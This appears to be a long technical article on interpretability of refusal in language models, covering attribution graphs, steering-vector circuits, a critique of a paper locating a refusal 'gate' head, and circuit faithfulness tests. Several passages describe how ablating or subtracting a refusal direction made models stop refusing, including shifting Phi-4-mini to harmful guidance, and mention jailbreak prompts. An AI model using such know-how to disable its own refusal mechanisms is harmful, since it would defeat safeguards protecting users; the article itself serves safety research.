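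The researchers made graphs for 200 varied harmful requests and found several dozen features that repeatedly contributed to refusals. Features for particular dangers, which were mostly active in ordinary text, fed into features for harmful requests, which were mostly active in chats. Transcoders trained only on ordinary text had very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that a model learns about many kinds of harm in its initial training, and that later training connects them to a general response. Herring and colleagues proposed something similar based on neuron scores, but the graphs also include proposed connections between features.

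In another case study, Anthropic examined how Haiku declines questions when it lacks the knowledge to answer. When asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, Haiku responded that it could find no record of him. In the graph, "can't answer" features appear to be active by default, and features for familiar people appear to suppress them. Consistent with this, activating the "known answer" features made the model name a sport for Batkin. But activating "unknown name" features did not make it refuse the same question about Michael Jordan, and the interventions often had to be much stronger than the features' natural activations, so the graph probably captured only part of the mechanism.

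### What the replacement model leaves out

The largest gap is in explaining attention. Because the method freezes attention patterns, a graph can show what a head copied from one position to another but not why it attended to that position. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), whose *circuit-tracer* software makes such graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters, warn that these graphs often miss features relevant to attention. Interventions don't necessarily reveal the gap. Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by reversing the activations of a supernode in the original model and seeing whether later features change as predicted, but they also hold the attention patterns fixed during these checks.

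One of Anthropic's experiments on Haiku shows how much freezing attention can affect the result. The model had begun to answer a disguised version of the bomb question, then refused at the start of its second sentence. The researchers suspected that features marking a new sentence were involved, so they set those features to zero. With attention frozen, the model still refused, and more directly, but when they let attention respond to the change, the model kept complying. The two versions support opposite conclusions about whether the refusal needs these features, and only the one with free attention reflects how the model normally runs.

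Error terms leave another gap because they have no incoming edges, so tracing stops when it reaches one. In a joint review from five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors report that error terms are often too common for them to trace the important circuits. They also call the graphs "execution traces" because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Similarly, a graph of one refusal doesn't directly show how the model refuses in general. Graphs also include only active features, so they can't explain why a refusal feature failed to activate on a jailbreak prompt.

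A replacement model can produce the right outputs through the wrong steps. Suppose the real model computes "bomb", then "weapon request", then "refuse". A cross-layer feature for "bomb" can write directly to the later layers and skip the middle step. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows this in a small logic network whose true steps are known. The usual training penalty on active features can encourage the shortcut, because skipping a step uses fewer features. The post also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, in which cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour. A summary that gives the order of steps in a refusal should therefore name the kind of transcoder used.

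Using the model's own neurons avoids reconstruction errors. Arora and colleagues did this for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five groups altered the model's answer in ways that fitted their labels, but changing the sixth, "state", did not alter it. The six-part diagram leaves out more than 90% of the selected neurons, and the method still freezes attention when it computes the scores.

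### How a refusal direction acts through the model's parts

Cheng and colleagues connected circuits to the refusal direction, which the work described so far does not do. They set out to explain how steering changes a model's output. They ran a model on the same text with and without a refusal vector added at every token. They then used integrated gradients to score each edge after the steering layer by how much it shifted the next-token prediction from the unsteered choice to the steered one. They did this at every position in the response where the two choices differed.

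In Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, 8% to 11% of the edges were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect. For Gemma and Llama, the researchers compared three vectors: the difference in means and two trained on example responses. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but each pair of circuits shared at least about 90% of the smaller circuit's edges. Random edge sets of the same sizes would share less than 15%.

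The circuits were also largely interchangeable. A circuit found with one vector preserved most of the effect of the other vectors, whereas a random circuit twice the size preserved less than 10%. Much of each vector may be unnecessary, since Cheng and colleagues could set about 85% of the entries to zero in Gemma and 96% in Llama while keeping most of the effect. The vectors' important entries also coincided more often than expected by chance.

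The agreement is not fully independent, because the researchers used the difference in means to generate the compliant responses for training the other two vectors. They also added all three at the same layer and studied only refusal. Some edges might carry almost any vector added at that layer, so a circuit for steering an unrelated behaviour, such as writing style, would be a useful comparison.

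To find out how the vector acts, Cheng and colleagues blocked one route at a time:

| Blocked route | Average loss of steering performance |
|---|---|
| Changes in where heads attend | 9% |
| All changes in what heads copy | 64% |
| The vector's direct effect on what heads copy | 47% |
| The vector's direct effect on MLPs | 45% |

Steering thus works much more through what heads copy than through where they attend. This may be partly because steering adds the same vector at every position, which changes all the keys in a similar way and does little to make a head favour one earlier token over another. A refusal signal that arises naturally at a few positions could affect attention more, so the 9% figure doesn't show that attribution graphs can safely ignore attention patterns.

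MLPs matter about as much as the copying does, so a summary that described only the heads would omit a large part of the circuit. Between 47% and 57% of the highest-scoring edges led into MLPs, and 12% to 33% led into the inputs from which heads copy. In Llama, blocking the vector's direct effect on MLPs cut its success rate on harmful prompts from 85% to 9%, while blocking its direct effect on copying cut it to 47%. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the MLPs closely.

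The researchers could describe more precisely how the heads read a direction. A head multiplies whatever it copies by fixed weights, so multiplying the refusal vector by the same weights gives the head's direct response to it. Only the size of this response varies between prompts. The researchers compared the response with the output vectors for words in the vocabulary. For one head in layer 16 of Gemma, the closest matches included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". The matches were less clear for some other heads. The paper's figure pairs a layer 17 head with "never" and "malignant", but most of that head's top 20 matches are unrelated words and fragments.

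For the invented Model M, a steering experiment like this could test whether the two heads in layer 20 read the refusal direction, but not whether the neurons in layers 14 to 16 write it, because the researchers supply the vector themselves.

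## One refusal circuit followed from experiment to summary

In April 2026 Frank published *How Alignment Routes*, which attributes a model's refusal of sensitive questions to a few attention heads. Its abstract is a circuit summary, and the paper gives enough detail to compare most of the abstract's sentences with the experiments behind them. The comparison is easier because Frank later revised the paper, describing several measurements differently and adding tests of the models' written responses.

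### Detection, a gate and amplifiers

The study grew out of Frank's earlier work on political censorship. Frank had asked four models about Tiananmen Square in Chinese. One produced propaganda, one gave facts, one made things up and one deflected, although probes could detect the political topic in all four. Censorship suits this kind of research because the sensitive topics are known, models differ widely in how they respond, and anyone can check the facts a model withholds. Frank called the step between recognising a topic and responding to it "routing". In that first study, the term described how interventions changed a model's behaviour and did not refer to a place in the model.

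*How Alignment Routes* looks for where detection leads to refusal, mainly in Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 attention heads in 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. According to Frank, head 17 in layer 17, the "gate", reads the detection signal from layers 15 and 16 and writes a vector to the residual stream. Heads in layers 22 and 23, the "amplifiers", respond to this vector by pushing the model further towards refusal.

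Frank used matched pairs of prompts, such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and the same question about the Berlin Wall. The search for the gate began with 24 pairs, and the main tests used 120 pairs on 15 political topics. A separate set paired 120 harmful requests with harmless ones to study safety refusal.

By automated scoring, Qwen3-8B refused only 8% of the 120 political prompts, including all eight about Tiananmen Square. In another run, the automated scorer counted nine refusals, while two human raters counted 22 and 44. Most of the prompts used to study this refusal circuit therefore didn't produce a clear refusal. The experiments mostly measure how far the model leans towards refusing, not whether it refuses.

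### Three methods, three rankings

Frank began with direct logit attribution, which measures how much each part of a model adds directly to the score of a possible next word. As *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sets out, a word's logit is the dot product of that word's output vector, $w_y$, with the final residual stream. If we leave aside rescaling, the logit splits into one term for each part's output $x_c$:

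$$\text{logit}(y) = w_y \cdot h_L = \sum_c w_y \cdot x_c$$

For refusal, we replace $w_y$ with the same kind of refusing-minus-answering direction that separated neurons A and B earlier:

$$\text{DLA}_c = (w_{\text{refuse}} - w_{\text{answer}}) \cdot x_c$$

If that difference is $(0.5, -0.5)$ and a head's output is $(2, 1)$, the head scores $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. Frank averaged common openings such as "I" and "Sorry" for the refusing word, and used the first word of the model's reply to the control prompt as the answering word. The "routing signal" is the difference between a head's scores on the sensitive prompt and on its control.

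The highest-scoring heads were in layers 28 to 35, and the gate ranked below 150th. The gate's low rank is less surprising given that the method measures only a part's direct effect on the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that finding indirect effects, which pass through later parts, requires interventions.

The two kinds of effect can differ greatly. *reward-lens* (2026) compares them in reward models, which score responses during training. In one example, the last three MLPs had the largest direct contributions, but patching had the largest effects in the first two layers. When all 64 attention and MLP blocks of one model were ranked by each measure, the rankings had a slightly negative correlation on average (−0.26), though each comparison used only one pair of responses.

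Frank next removed the political direction from one head's output at a time and measured how far the routing signal fell. Removing it from a head in layer 22 caused the largest fall, 8.8%. The gate ranked sixth, at 1.8%.

The last step was patching, which the paper calls interchange testing. Frank patched one head at a time, in both directions between a sensitive prompt and its control. A head that passes both the necessity and sufficiency tests counts as a trigger, and one that passes only the necessity test counts as an amplifier. The gate, with effects of 1.1% and 0.3%, had the highest combined score, 64% above that of the leading amplifier.

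The three methods ranked the gate below 150th, sixth and first. Patching produced the first-place ranking, so the choice rests on patching, although Frank writes in the April version that only the "convergence" of the three methods identifies the gate. According to the revised version, Frank patched only the ten highest-ranked heads from the previous step, so the gate ranked first of ten, and one of the other 1,142 heads could have a stronger trigger effect.

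The small candidate set also undermines a claim about stability. Frank repeatedly resampled the prompt pairs and checked whether the top ten heads changed. They never changed under patching, and the April version presents this as evidence that the ranking is perfectly stable. But if only ten heads were candidates, the top ten could not have changed. Better evidence of stability is that the gate, found on 24 pairs, replicated on a set of 32 and on the full 120.

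### A small effect with a small p-value

Frank reports $p < 0.001$ for the gate. The test randomly flips the signs of the measured effects, pair by pair, to see how often chance alone would give a score as high as the gate's. None of the 10,000 tries gave one, even when Frank took the best of the ten heads each time. The gate's effect is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but the test doesn't measure how large the effect is.

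Suppose a head's effect averages 1.1% and typically varies by 3 percentage points between pairs. With 24 pairs, the average is 1.8 standard errors above zero, which is inconclusive. With 120 pairs, the same 1.1% average is 4 standard errors above zero, which is very strong evidence of an effect.

It is also unclear what the 1.1% is a percentage of. The April version calls it a share of the routing signal. The revised version bases the same figure on the probability the model assigns to its control-prompt reply when that reply follows the sensitive prompt instead. Patching the gate closes 1.1% of the gap between the two prompts.

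A weakness of this second measure is that even a model that censors nothing is unlikely to answer a question about Tiananmen Square with a reply about the Berlin Wall. A head that only carries the topic of the question could therefore pass both patching tests. Patching between two uncensored topics, such as the Berlin Wall and the moon landing, would show how much of the effect comes from the topic alone.

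### The knockout test

To test whether the gate drives the amplifiers, Frank set the gate's activation to zero and measured the direct contributions of six later heads. Five of the contributions fell by 5% to 26%, and the sixth rose by 10%.

Frank then did the same with ten random heads from layers 13 to 19, using 20 prompt pairs. All ten come before the amplifiers, so they are a reasonable control. The random heads suppressed the later heads by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most. The gate suppressed them by 10.5% on average, about three standard deviations above the random average. But with only ten heads to compare, the gate would have had about a one in eleven chance of ranking first even if it were just another head from those layers.

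The test worked less well in the other two models that Frank analysed fully. In Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, three of five later heads clearly weakened. The April version also reports that three of five weakened in Gemma-2-2B, but two of those five, including one of the three reported as weakened, come before the gate, so the gate can't have affected them. The revised version excludes both and suggests that their apparent changes came from the rescaling step before the output. Of the three heads that come after the gate, two weakened and one strengthened.

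### Why a trigger might matter

Frank explains the gate's low attribution score by describing the gate as "a trigger, not a carrier", meaning that it contributes little to the refusal directly but controls the components that produce it.

The argument holds in general. Suppose a gate directly adds 0.05 to the refusal margin and also writes a signal that makes six later heads add 0.5 each. Direct logit attribution would attribute only 0.05 of the total 3.05 to the gate, or less than 2%, even though removing the gate would eliminate all 3.05.

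However, patching measures these indirect effects too. In the invented model, patching the gate would remove 100% of the margin, while in Qwen3-8B it removed 1.1%. The thermostat comparison explains why a head can rank below 150th on direct contribution and still matter, but not why the total effect is so small. Such a small effect is a reason to look for other components that control refusal.

Frank's best reply is that the gate is one of several redundant heads, so patching it alone understates the group's effect, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. The paper describes "a distributed trigger with one dominant entry point", and four other heads in layer 17 also make large contributions just after the gate writes. Patching ten heads across five layers had 3.3 times the effect of patching the gate alone, which is consistent with redundancy. But if the trigger is a group of heads, a summary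 should describe the group.

Frank also notes that just after layer 17, the gate has the second-largest contribution of any head up to that point, but it is no longer in the top 20 at the output. The April version attributes this fall to later heads amplifying the gate's signal. The revised version removes that explanation because the gate's own contribution stays fixed while more heads enter the ranking, so its rank would fall even if no later head used its signal.

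### The abstract compared with the evidence

The version of the *How Alignment Routes* abstract listed by ICML, a machine learning conference, has the strongest wording. The comparison below omits the sentences on encoded prompts.

**The gate "reads detected content" and triggers amplifiers.** Some evidence supports "reads detected content". The gate attends mostly to the politically relevant word on sensitive prompts and to punctuation on the controls. The amplifiers attend to formatting and position, so they don't appear to examine the topic again. The knockout test is evidence that the gate influences the amplifiers, but in the five cases where removing the gate weakens them at all, they keep 74% to 95% of their contributions, so "triggers" is too strong.

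The sentence also omits the MLPs, so a reader of the abstract would not learn that they are involved. When Frank patched whole MLP layers in Qwen3-8B, the most influential ones had average effects of 5.2 to 8.7, compared with about 2 for the gate on the same scale. The comparison is uneven because an MLP layer is much larger than one head. Frank lists not breaking the MLPs down into features as a limitation.

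**The gate is "causally necessary".** In the weakest sense it is, since the measured signal falls slightly without it. Most readers will take the phrase to mean that the model can't refuse, or refuses much less, without the gate. The revised paper tests this in Phi-4-mini with human raters who did not know which intervention had produced each response:

| Heads intervened on in Phi-4-mini | Refusals |
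|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The gate alone | 32 of 33 |
| A group of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

Intervening on the gate alone made no clear difference to refusal, but intervening on the larger group reduced it. No test condition used 26 random heads, so we can't tell how much of that drop depends on which heads Frank chose. In Gemma-2-2B, intervening on all the selected groups together reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30, by automated scoring.

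The claim that the gate and amplifier are single heads in smaller models and bands of heads in larger ones does not fit the smaller models. Qwen3-8B has several amplifiers, and in Phi-4-mini a single head was not enough to change refusal. The three full analyses cover models of 2, 3.8 and 8 billion parameters, so the evidence about larger models comes from screening individual heads.

Frank reports finding "the same motif" through patching in twelve models from six labs, but carried out the full analysis, including the knockout test, in only three. For the other nine, the paper reports the head with the highest combined patching score. Every model has a highest-scoring head, whether or not it has a gate. The revised version calls these results "operational screens".

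In three of the nine models (Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B), the named head is in the last layer and has no later heads to trigger, so it isn't the gate of a gate-and-amplifier circuit. For Llama-3.3-70B, the best candidate depended on how Frank drew up the shortlist. The stronger of two candidates had a slightly negative score for starting a refusal, and the revised version no longer treats it as a trigger.

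The candidate also depends on the choice of prompts. In Llama-3.2-3B it was in layer 13 when Frank used 16 prompt pairs and in layer 27 with 120. Frank concluded that small sets can produce circuits that don't generalise, and used at least 120 pairs for the main claims. The paper reports no larger set for Llama, so we don't know whether 120 pairs are enough for that model.

The training method can also change the circuit. Nguyen and colleagues used three methods to train the same base version of Llama-3.1-8B to refuse. After ordinary fine-tuning on example responses, the most influential component was an attention head. After fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning, it was an MLP. After training on preferred and rejected responses, the influence was spread over several MLPs. An account of refusal based on attention heads in one version of a model may therefore not hold for another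 version.

**Ablation weakens up to 58-fold in larger models, so patching is "the only reliable audit".** These are the largest single-head effects in the four pairs of models that Frank compares:

| Models | Ablation effect, small to large | Patching effect, small to large |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 1.015 to 0.129 | 8.4% to 1.9% |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 0.137 to 0.105 | 1.1% to 3.2% |
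| Phi-4, 3.8B and 14B | 1.422 to 0.083 | 3.4% to 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 0.906 to 0.016 | 2.4% to 1.3% |

Ablation effects fell in every pair, but only by a quarter in Qwen3. Patching effects fell in three of the four. The columns aren't directly comparable, because patching effects are percentages of each model's own gap and ablation effects are raw amounts. So part of the 58-fold drop between the two Qwen2.5 models could come from a difference in scale. Size doesn't predict the ablation effect well across the panel. The effect was 0.382 in Llama-3.3-70B, the fourth largest of the twelve, and 0.015 in Mistral-7B, the smallest.

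The results suggest that ablating one head at a time may find little in a large model. They don't show that patching is reliable there. To show that, researchers would need to check whether patching finds the gate in a large model where the gate is already known.

The abstract's best-supported claim about behaviour is that changing the detection signal controls the response, from refusal through evasion to factual answers. Subtracting a difference-in-means direction at the detection layer lowered Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on Tiananmen questions from 100% to 0%. Those percentages are based on only eight prompts, and judge models assigned the "evasion" and "factual" labels. On harmful requests, the same kind of intervention shifted Phi-4-mini from refusal to harmful guidance, according to the judges.

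These results show that the models still have the knowledge they withhold. They provide little evidence about the gate, because the intervention changes the residual stream, which every later head and MLP takes as input. Intervening on Arditi and colleagues' direction would have a similar effect whether or not a gate existed.

**Thresholds vary by topic and language, and the circuit moves between model generations while benchmarks "register no change".** Adding the direction to control prompts had different effects by topic, producing 75% refusal in the Xinjiang category and none in the Hong Kong category, with eight prompts in each. Across 16 pairs of political questions, the Chinese versions gave higher activations at the gate's layer, but Frank did not measure a threshold for each language.

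Qwen models from successive generations shared at most two of their top 20 heads. But head numbers don't correspond between separately trained models, so we should expect low overlap even if the mechanism hasn't changed. Behaviour also changed. In Frank's own comparison on 24 prompts, refusal fell from 33% in Qwen3-8B to zero in two Qwen3.5 models, a drop that any refusal test on those topics would detect.

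### A summary that matches the evidence

Here is a version of the abstract's claims that the experiments support:

In Qwen3-8B, one attention head in layer 17 attends to politically sensitive words and has a small effect on the model's response. It had the highest combined score of ten heads tested by patching, but patching it changed the measured signal by only about 1%. Setting it to zero weakened five of six selected later heads by 5% to 26%, and its average effect was larger than any of ten random heads had. Whole MLP layers had larger effects, which remain unexplained. Phi-4-mini showed a similar pattern, and the evidence from Gemma-2-2B was weaker. In nine other models, patching identified a candidate head, but no experiment tested whether it drives later heads. Intervening on the candidate head alone did not clearly reduce refusal in Phi-4-mini, whereas intervening on 26 heads reduced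 it from 33 of 33 responses to 14. Steering the residual stream can stop refusals, which shows that the models retain the withheld knowledge, but not that the layer 17 head controls access to it.

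## Testing whether a whole circuit accounts for the behaviour

Frank tested most heads one at a time, so the circuit may omit parts that produce most of the behaviour, such as the unexplained MLP layers in Qwen3-8B. To check for such gaps, researchers ablate either the circuit or everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $G$ be the set of all the model's parts and $C$ the set in the circuit. Let $m(X)$ be the average score, such as the refusal margin, when the parts in $X$ run normally and researchers ablate all the others. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define faithfulness as

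$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything ablated. A completeness score applies the same formula to the rest of the model, without the circuit:

$$Q(C) = \frac{m(G \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the refusal margin is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated, 3.3 for the circuit alone and 1.2 for the rest of the model alone. Faithfulness is $(3.3 - 0.5)/(4.0 - 0.5) = 0.8$, where 1 is ideal. The completeness score is $(1.2 - 0.5)/(4.0 - 0.5) = 0.2$, where 0 is ideal because nothing outside the circuit should produce the behaviour.

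These two scores happen to add up to 1, but they often won't, so researchers need to measure both. If the model has a backup route to refusal outside the circuit, faithfulness could be 0.8 and the completeness score 0.7. If refusal needs one part inside the circuit and another outside it, both scores could be close to 0.

A faithfulness of 0.8 may also simply be a target that the researchers chose in advance. Rai and colleagues explain that researchers usually rank the edges and keep the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%, so the result of the search is the size of the circuit.

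Minimality means that the circuit contains no unnecessary parts. The simplest test removes one part $v$ from the circuit and measures the fall in faithfulness, but this misses parts that back each other up. A more forgiving test first removes some other set of parts, $K$, and looks for the choice of $K$ that makes $v$ matter most:

$$M(v) = \max_{K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}} \big|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))\big|$$

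The circuit is minimal if $M(v)$ exceeds a chosen threshold for every part. In the example, removing head A might lower the circuit's margin only from 3.3 to 3.2, a fall in faithfulness of 0.03. If researchers first remove its backup, head B, then removing A might lower the margin from 3.2 to 1.8, a fall in faithfulness of 0.4. Head A therefore belongs in the circuit. A circuit of 30 parts has over 500 million possible choices of $K$ for each part, so researchers can try only a few.

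### Causal scrubbing

A faithfulness score doesn't depend on what researchers think each part does. They could swap all the labels in a circuit diagram and the score would stay the same. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a stricter test because it also checks the labels. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes it as two conditions:

1. If researchers claim that two activations of a part mean the same thing, swapping one for the other should not affect the behaviour.
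2. If they claim that a part is irrelevant, they should be able to replace its activation with any value it takes on ordinary training text.

Suppose the summary for the invented Model M describes a neuron in layer 15 as signalling that a request is harmful. The neuron's activation is 4 on requests about fraud and 8 on requests about weapons. The first condition requires the model to still refuse a weapons request when researchers replace the 8 with a 4. If it complies, later layers must be using the difference between 4 and 8, so the neuron carries more information than whether a request is harmful. The ordinary faithfulness test would not reveal this, because it does not change the neuron's activations.

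OpenAI's weight-sparse study, published in November 2025, shows how hard the conditions are to meet. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (all but about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models). They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 edges, so a person could check every connection.

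The researchers state that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. To test whether each node could be described as simply on or off, they allowed it only two values, one low and one high. This often preserved performance, but not on every task. Some nodes needed three values, for instance to distinguish text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. The second condition was much harder to meet than the mean-ablation test, even when they tested it alone.

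There was better evidence for what each part does in one circuit, which counts nested brackets. In the proposed description, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If so, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A circuit summary of refusal could be tested in the same way if it predicted which unusual requests the model would wrongly answer.

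### How the replacement value changes the score

Every score above depends on what researchers substitute for the ablated parts. The example set $m(\varnothing)$ to a small margin, 0.5, because mean ablation removes most of the information about the request. If researchers instead insert activations from a matched harmless prompt, the fully ablated model will behave as the intact model does on that prompt, with a margin of perhaps −4.0. If the circuit alone still scored 3.3, its faithfulness would rise from 0.8 to $7.3/8.0 = 0.91$ with no change in the circuit.

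Patching between matched prompts can also miss parts of a circuit. In one of the Python tasks, the model had to track whether a variable was a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so patching between them left every part that tracked the name unchanged. The researchers found that patching gave good scores more easily than mean ablation, but produced unsatisfying circuits. "How do I steal a car?" and "How do I sell a car?" are both user questions, so patching between them would miss any part that detects a user's question, even if the model refuses only in conversations.

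The OpenAI researchers defend mean ablation by arguing that unnatural values should usually harm performance, which would make a circuit look worse than it is. Mean ablation could still remove variation that the model relies on, so they also ablated each circuit and confirmed that performance collapsed. However, before scoring a circuit, they rescaled and shifted its output logits to improve the fit. This step favours their circuits, and they say it is unclear whether it is justified in general.

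*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, November 2026) examines how a model learns arbitrary labels from its prompt, and its test result clearly depended on the values used to replace head outputs. The prompt might label pleasant sentences "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar", then give a new sentence to label. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao identified 67 attention heads with roles such as storing each example's category, finding matching examples and copying their labels. They kept these heads and the late MLPs, and replaced the output of every other head at the last position.

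In the first test, the output of each head outside the circuit was replaced with that head's average output on ordinary text. With rare words as labels, the margin between the right and wrong labels fell from 1.13 to −0.79. The margin was also about −0.8 when a random set of heads, or none, was kept. The test couldn't distinguish a good circuit from a bad one because the replacement values were so unlike the heads' usual outputs on this task.

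They then drew replacements from other prompts of the same kind with the same pair of labels. Gao and Gao report that a slightly larger circuit of 79 heads now kept about 60% of the margin. By the formula above, its faithfulness is 0.59 for made-up symbols such as "foo" and 0.51 for rare words, while random heads score close to 0. The labels had to match because mixing prompts with different labels in an earlier version of the test had moved results by up to a full unit of margin in either direction.

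When Gao and Gao added 110 more heads, the circuit did better than the full model. Its margin was higher by 0.89 for symbols and 1.26 for rare words, a faithfulness of about 2.3, because many heads outside the circuit work against the answer and removing them helps. A score far above 1 means the circuit omits parts that normally suppress the behaviour, although Gao and Gao call it complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. A refusal circuit could get such a score by leaving out everything that favours compliance, and it would then refuse harmless requests that the full model answers.

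The circuit also fails the simple test of minimality, because ablating any single head lowered the margin by at most 0.14. Gao and Gao did not run the more forgiving test, but they give a reason for the large number of heads. No head adds more than 0.2 to the margin directly, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven. But the heads are not interchangeable. Removing 17 of the 20 main heads that find matching examples lowered the margin by 0.89, and quadrupling the strength of the other three recovered only about half of that.

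Gao and Gao replaced outputs only at the last position, so the full model had already stored the examples. The result supports only their account of how the model retrieves a label. Their evidence about storage comes from separate patching experiments.

### Parts that recur and parts that are specific

A circuit can also pass all these tests if it consists of parts the model needs for every task. Li and Subramani tested for this in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They also tested whether the same parts recur from prompt to prompt. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, working out which of two people receives an object, finding an object's colour in a passage, and two sets of multiple-choice science questions.

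For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every part with a gradient-based estimate of patching and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit, $S$, consisted of the parts they had kept for at least half of the prompts. If $C_i$ is the circuit for prompt $i$, reuse is the average share of it that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

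They measured necessity by ablating the circuit and, separately, a random set of parts, then dividing the difference between the two resulting accuracies by the model's normal accuracy. If accuracy is normally 80%, and falls to 70% without the random parts and to 20% without the circuit, necessity is $(70 - 20)/80 \approx 0.63$. They measured specificity by also ablating each of the other five tasks' circuits and comparing the average loss of accuracy with the loss from ablating the task's own circuit. If accuracy on addition falls by 50 points without its own circuit and by an average of 45 without another task's, the specificity gap is 5 points.

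They did all this with two scoring methods, one based on integrated gradients and the other on relevance propagation. The reuse figures are medians and the rest are averages:

| Measure | Scoring method | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Reuse | Relevance propagation | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Necessity | Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.49 |
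| Necessity | Relevance propagation | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap | Integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap | Relevance propagation | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur from prompt to prompt, but ablating one task's circuit harms performance on other tasks about as much as on its own. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but they contain only about 4% of what matters on a typical prompt. Li and Subramani conclude that neither kind of circuit is both task-specific and consistent across prompts.

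The size of the units explains part of this. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, and its circuit for addition consisted of 24 of the MLP blocks. Any two circuits of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, so they would overlap heavily whatever the tasks were. Removing 24 of the 26 blocks would also ruin almost any ability, so the test could not show a specificity gap. Only two MLP blocks lie outside the circuit, so it can't be compared with a separate random set of the same size and type.

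The circuits in Llama and Qwen were more varied, but those for single prompts still included over 60% of the MLP blocks on average. The lack of specificity is therefore good evidence that such circuits are too coarse to isolate a task, but weaker evidence that the model does unrelated tasks in the same way, since one MLP block can contain thousands of neurons with different functions.

In a stricter experiment, Li and Subramani kept only the parts that appeared in every prompt's circuit and separated the parts two tasks shared from the parts only one task used. For every task except addition, ablating its exclusive parts did at least as much damage to other tasks as to the task itself. Ablating the parts exclusive to addition removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks.

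Building circuits from learned features instead of neurons did not resolve the trade-off. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features had an average reuse of 17%, compared with 9% for neuron circuits, and were about as specific. They were about a tenth the size, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons, so they would at least be easier to describe.

An ablation experiment on features suggests why a circuit shared across prompts can miss the important step. On the task with two people, ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the top features for each prompt made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani infer that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while different features select the name each time. A refusal circuit built from recurring parts could likewise capture the format of a chat request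 and miss the features that detect fraud in one prompt and weapons in another.

The scoring method affected which parts were in a circuit more than the task did. To compare two circuits, Li and Subramani divided the number of parts they share by the number that appear in either. For heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The second figure is inflated because integrated gradients tends to select MLP blocks.

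The replacement value made little difference here. With mean ablation instead of zero ablation, the specificity gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and MLP blocks, and 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons. These experiments compare circuits under the same kind of ablation, so a distortion that affects all of them equally would not change the conclusion, though it could change a faithfulness score.

### Transfer to other prompts

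High faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. In May 2026, Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing two tasks in one dataset: addition and recalling which object was in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found from an equal mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks.

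The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of the other two. Of its edges, 28% were in both the addition and boxes circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the boxes circuit and 2% were in neither. A researcher who assumed the dataset contained one task would have described two mechanisms as one. Datasets of harmful requests carry the same risk because they usually combine topics such as fraud, weapons and self-harm.

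Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject matter within four tasks: addition, the box task, identifying which person receives an object, and continuing a repeated sequence. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on the others. Across 136 pairs of versions in three models, the circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. For example, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that version but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

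These totals mostly describe the box task, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. All nine pairs of versions of the sequence task transferred both ways, but only 3 of the 21 pairs for the person-identification task did. The researchers counted any loss of faithfulness larger than the noise in their estimates as a failure, so a failure can be small.

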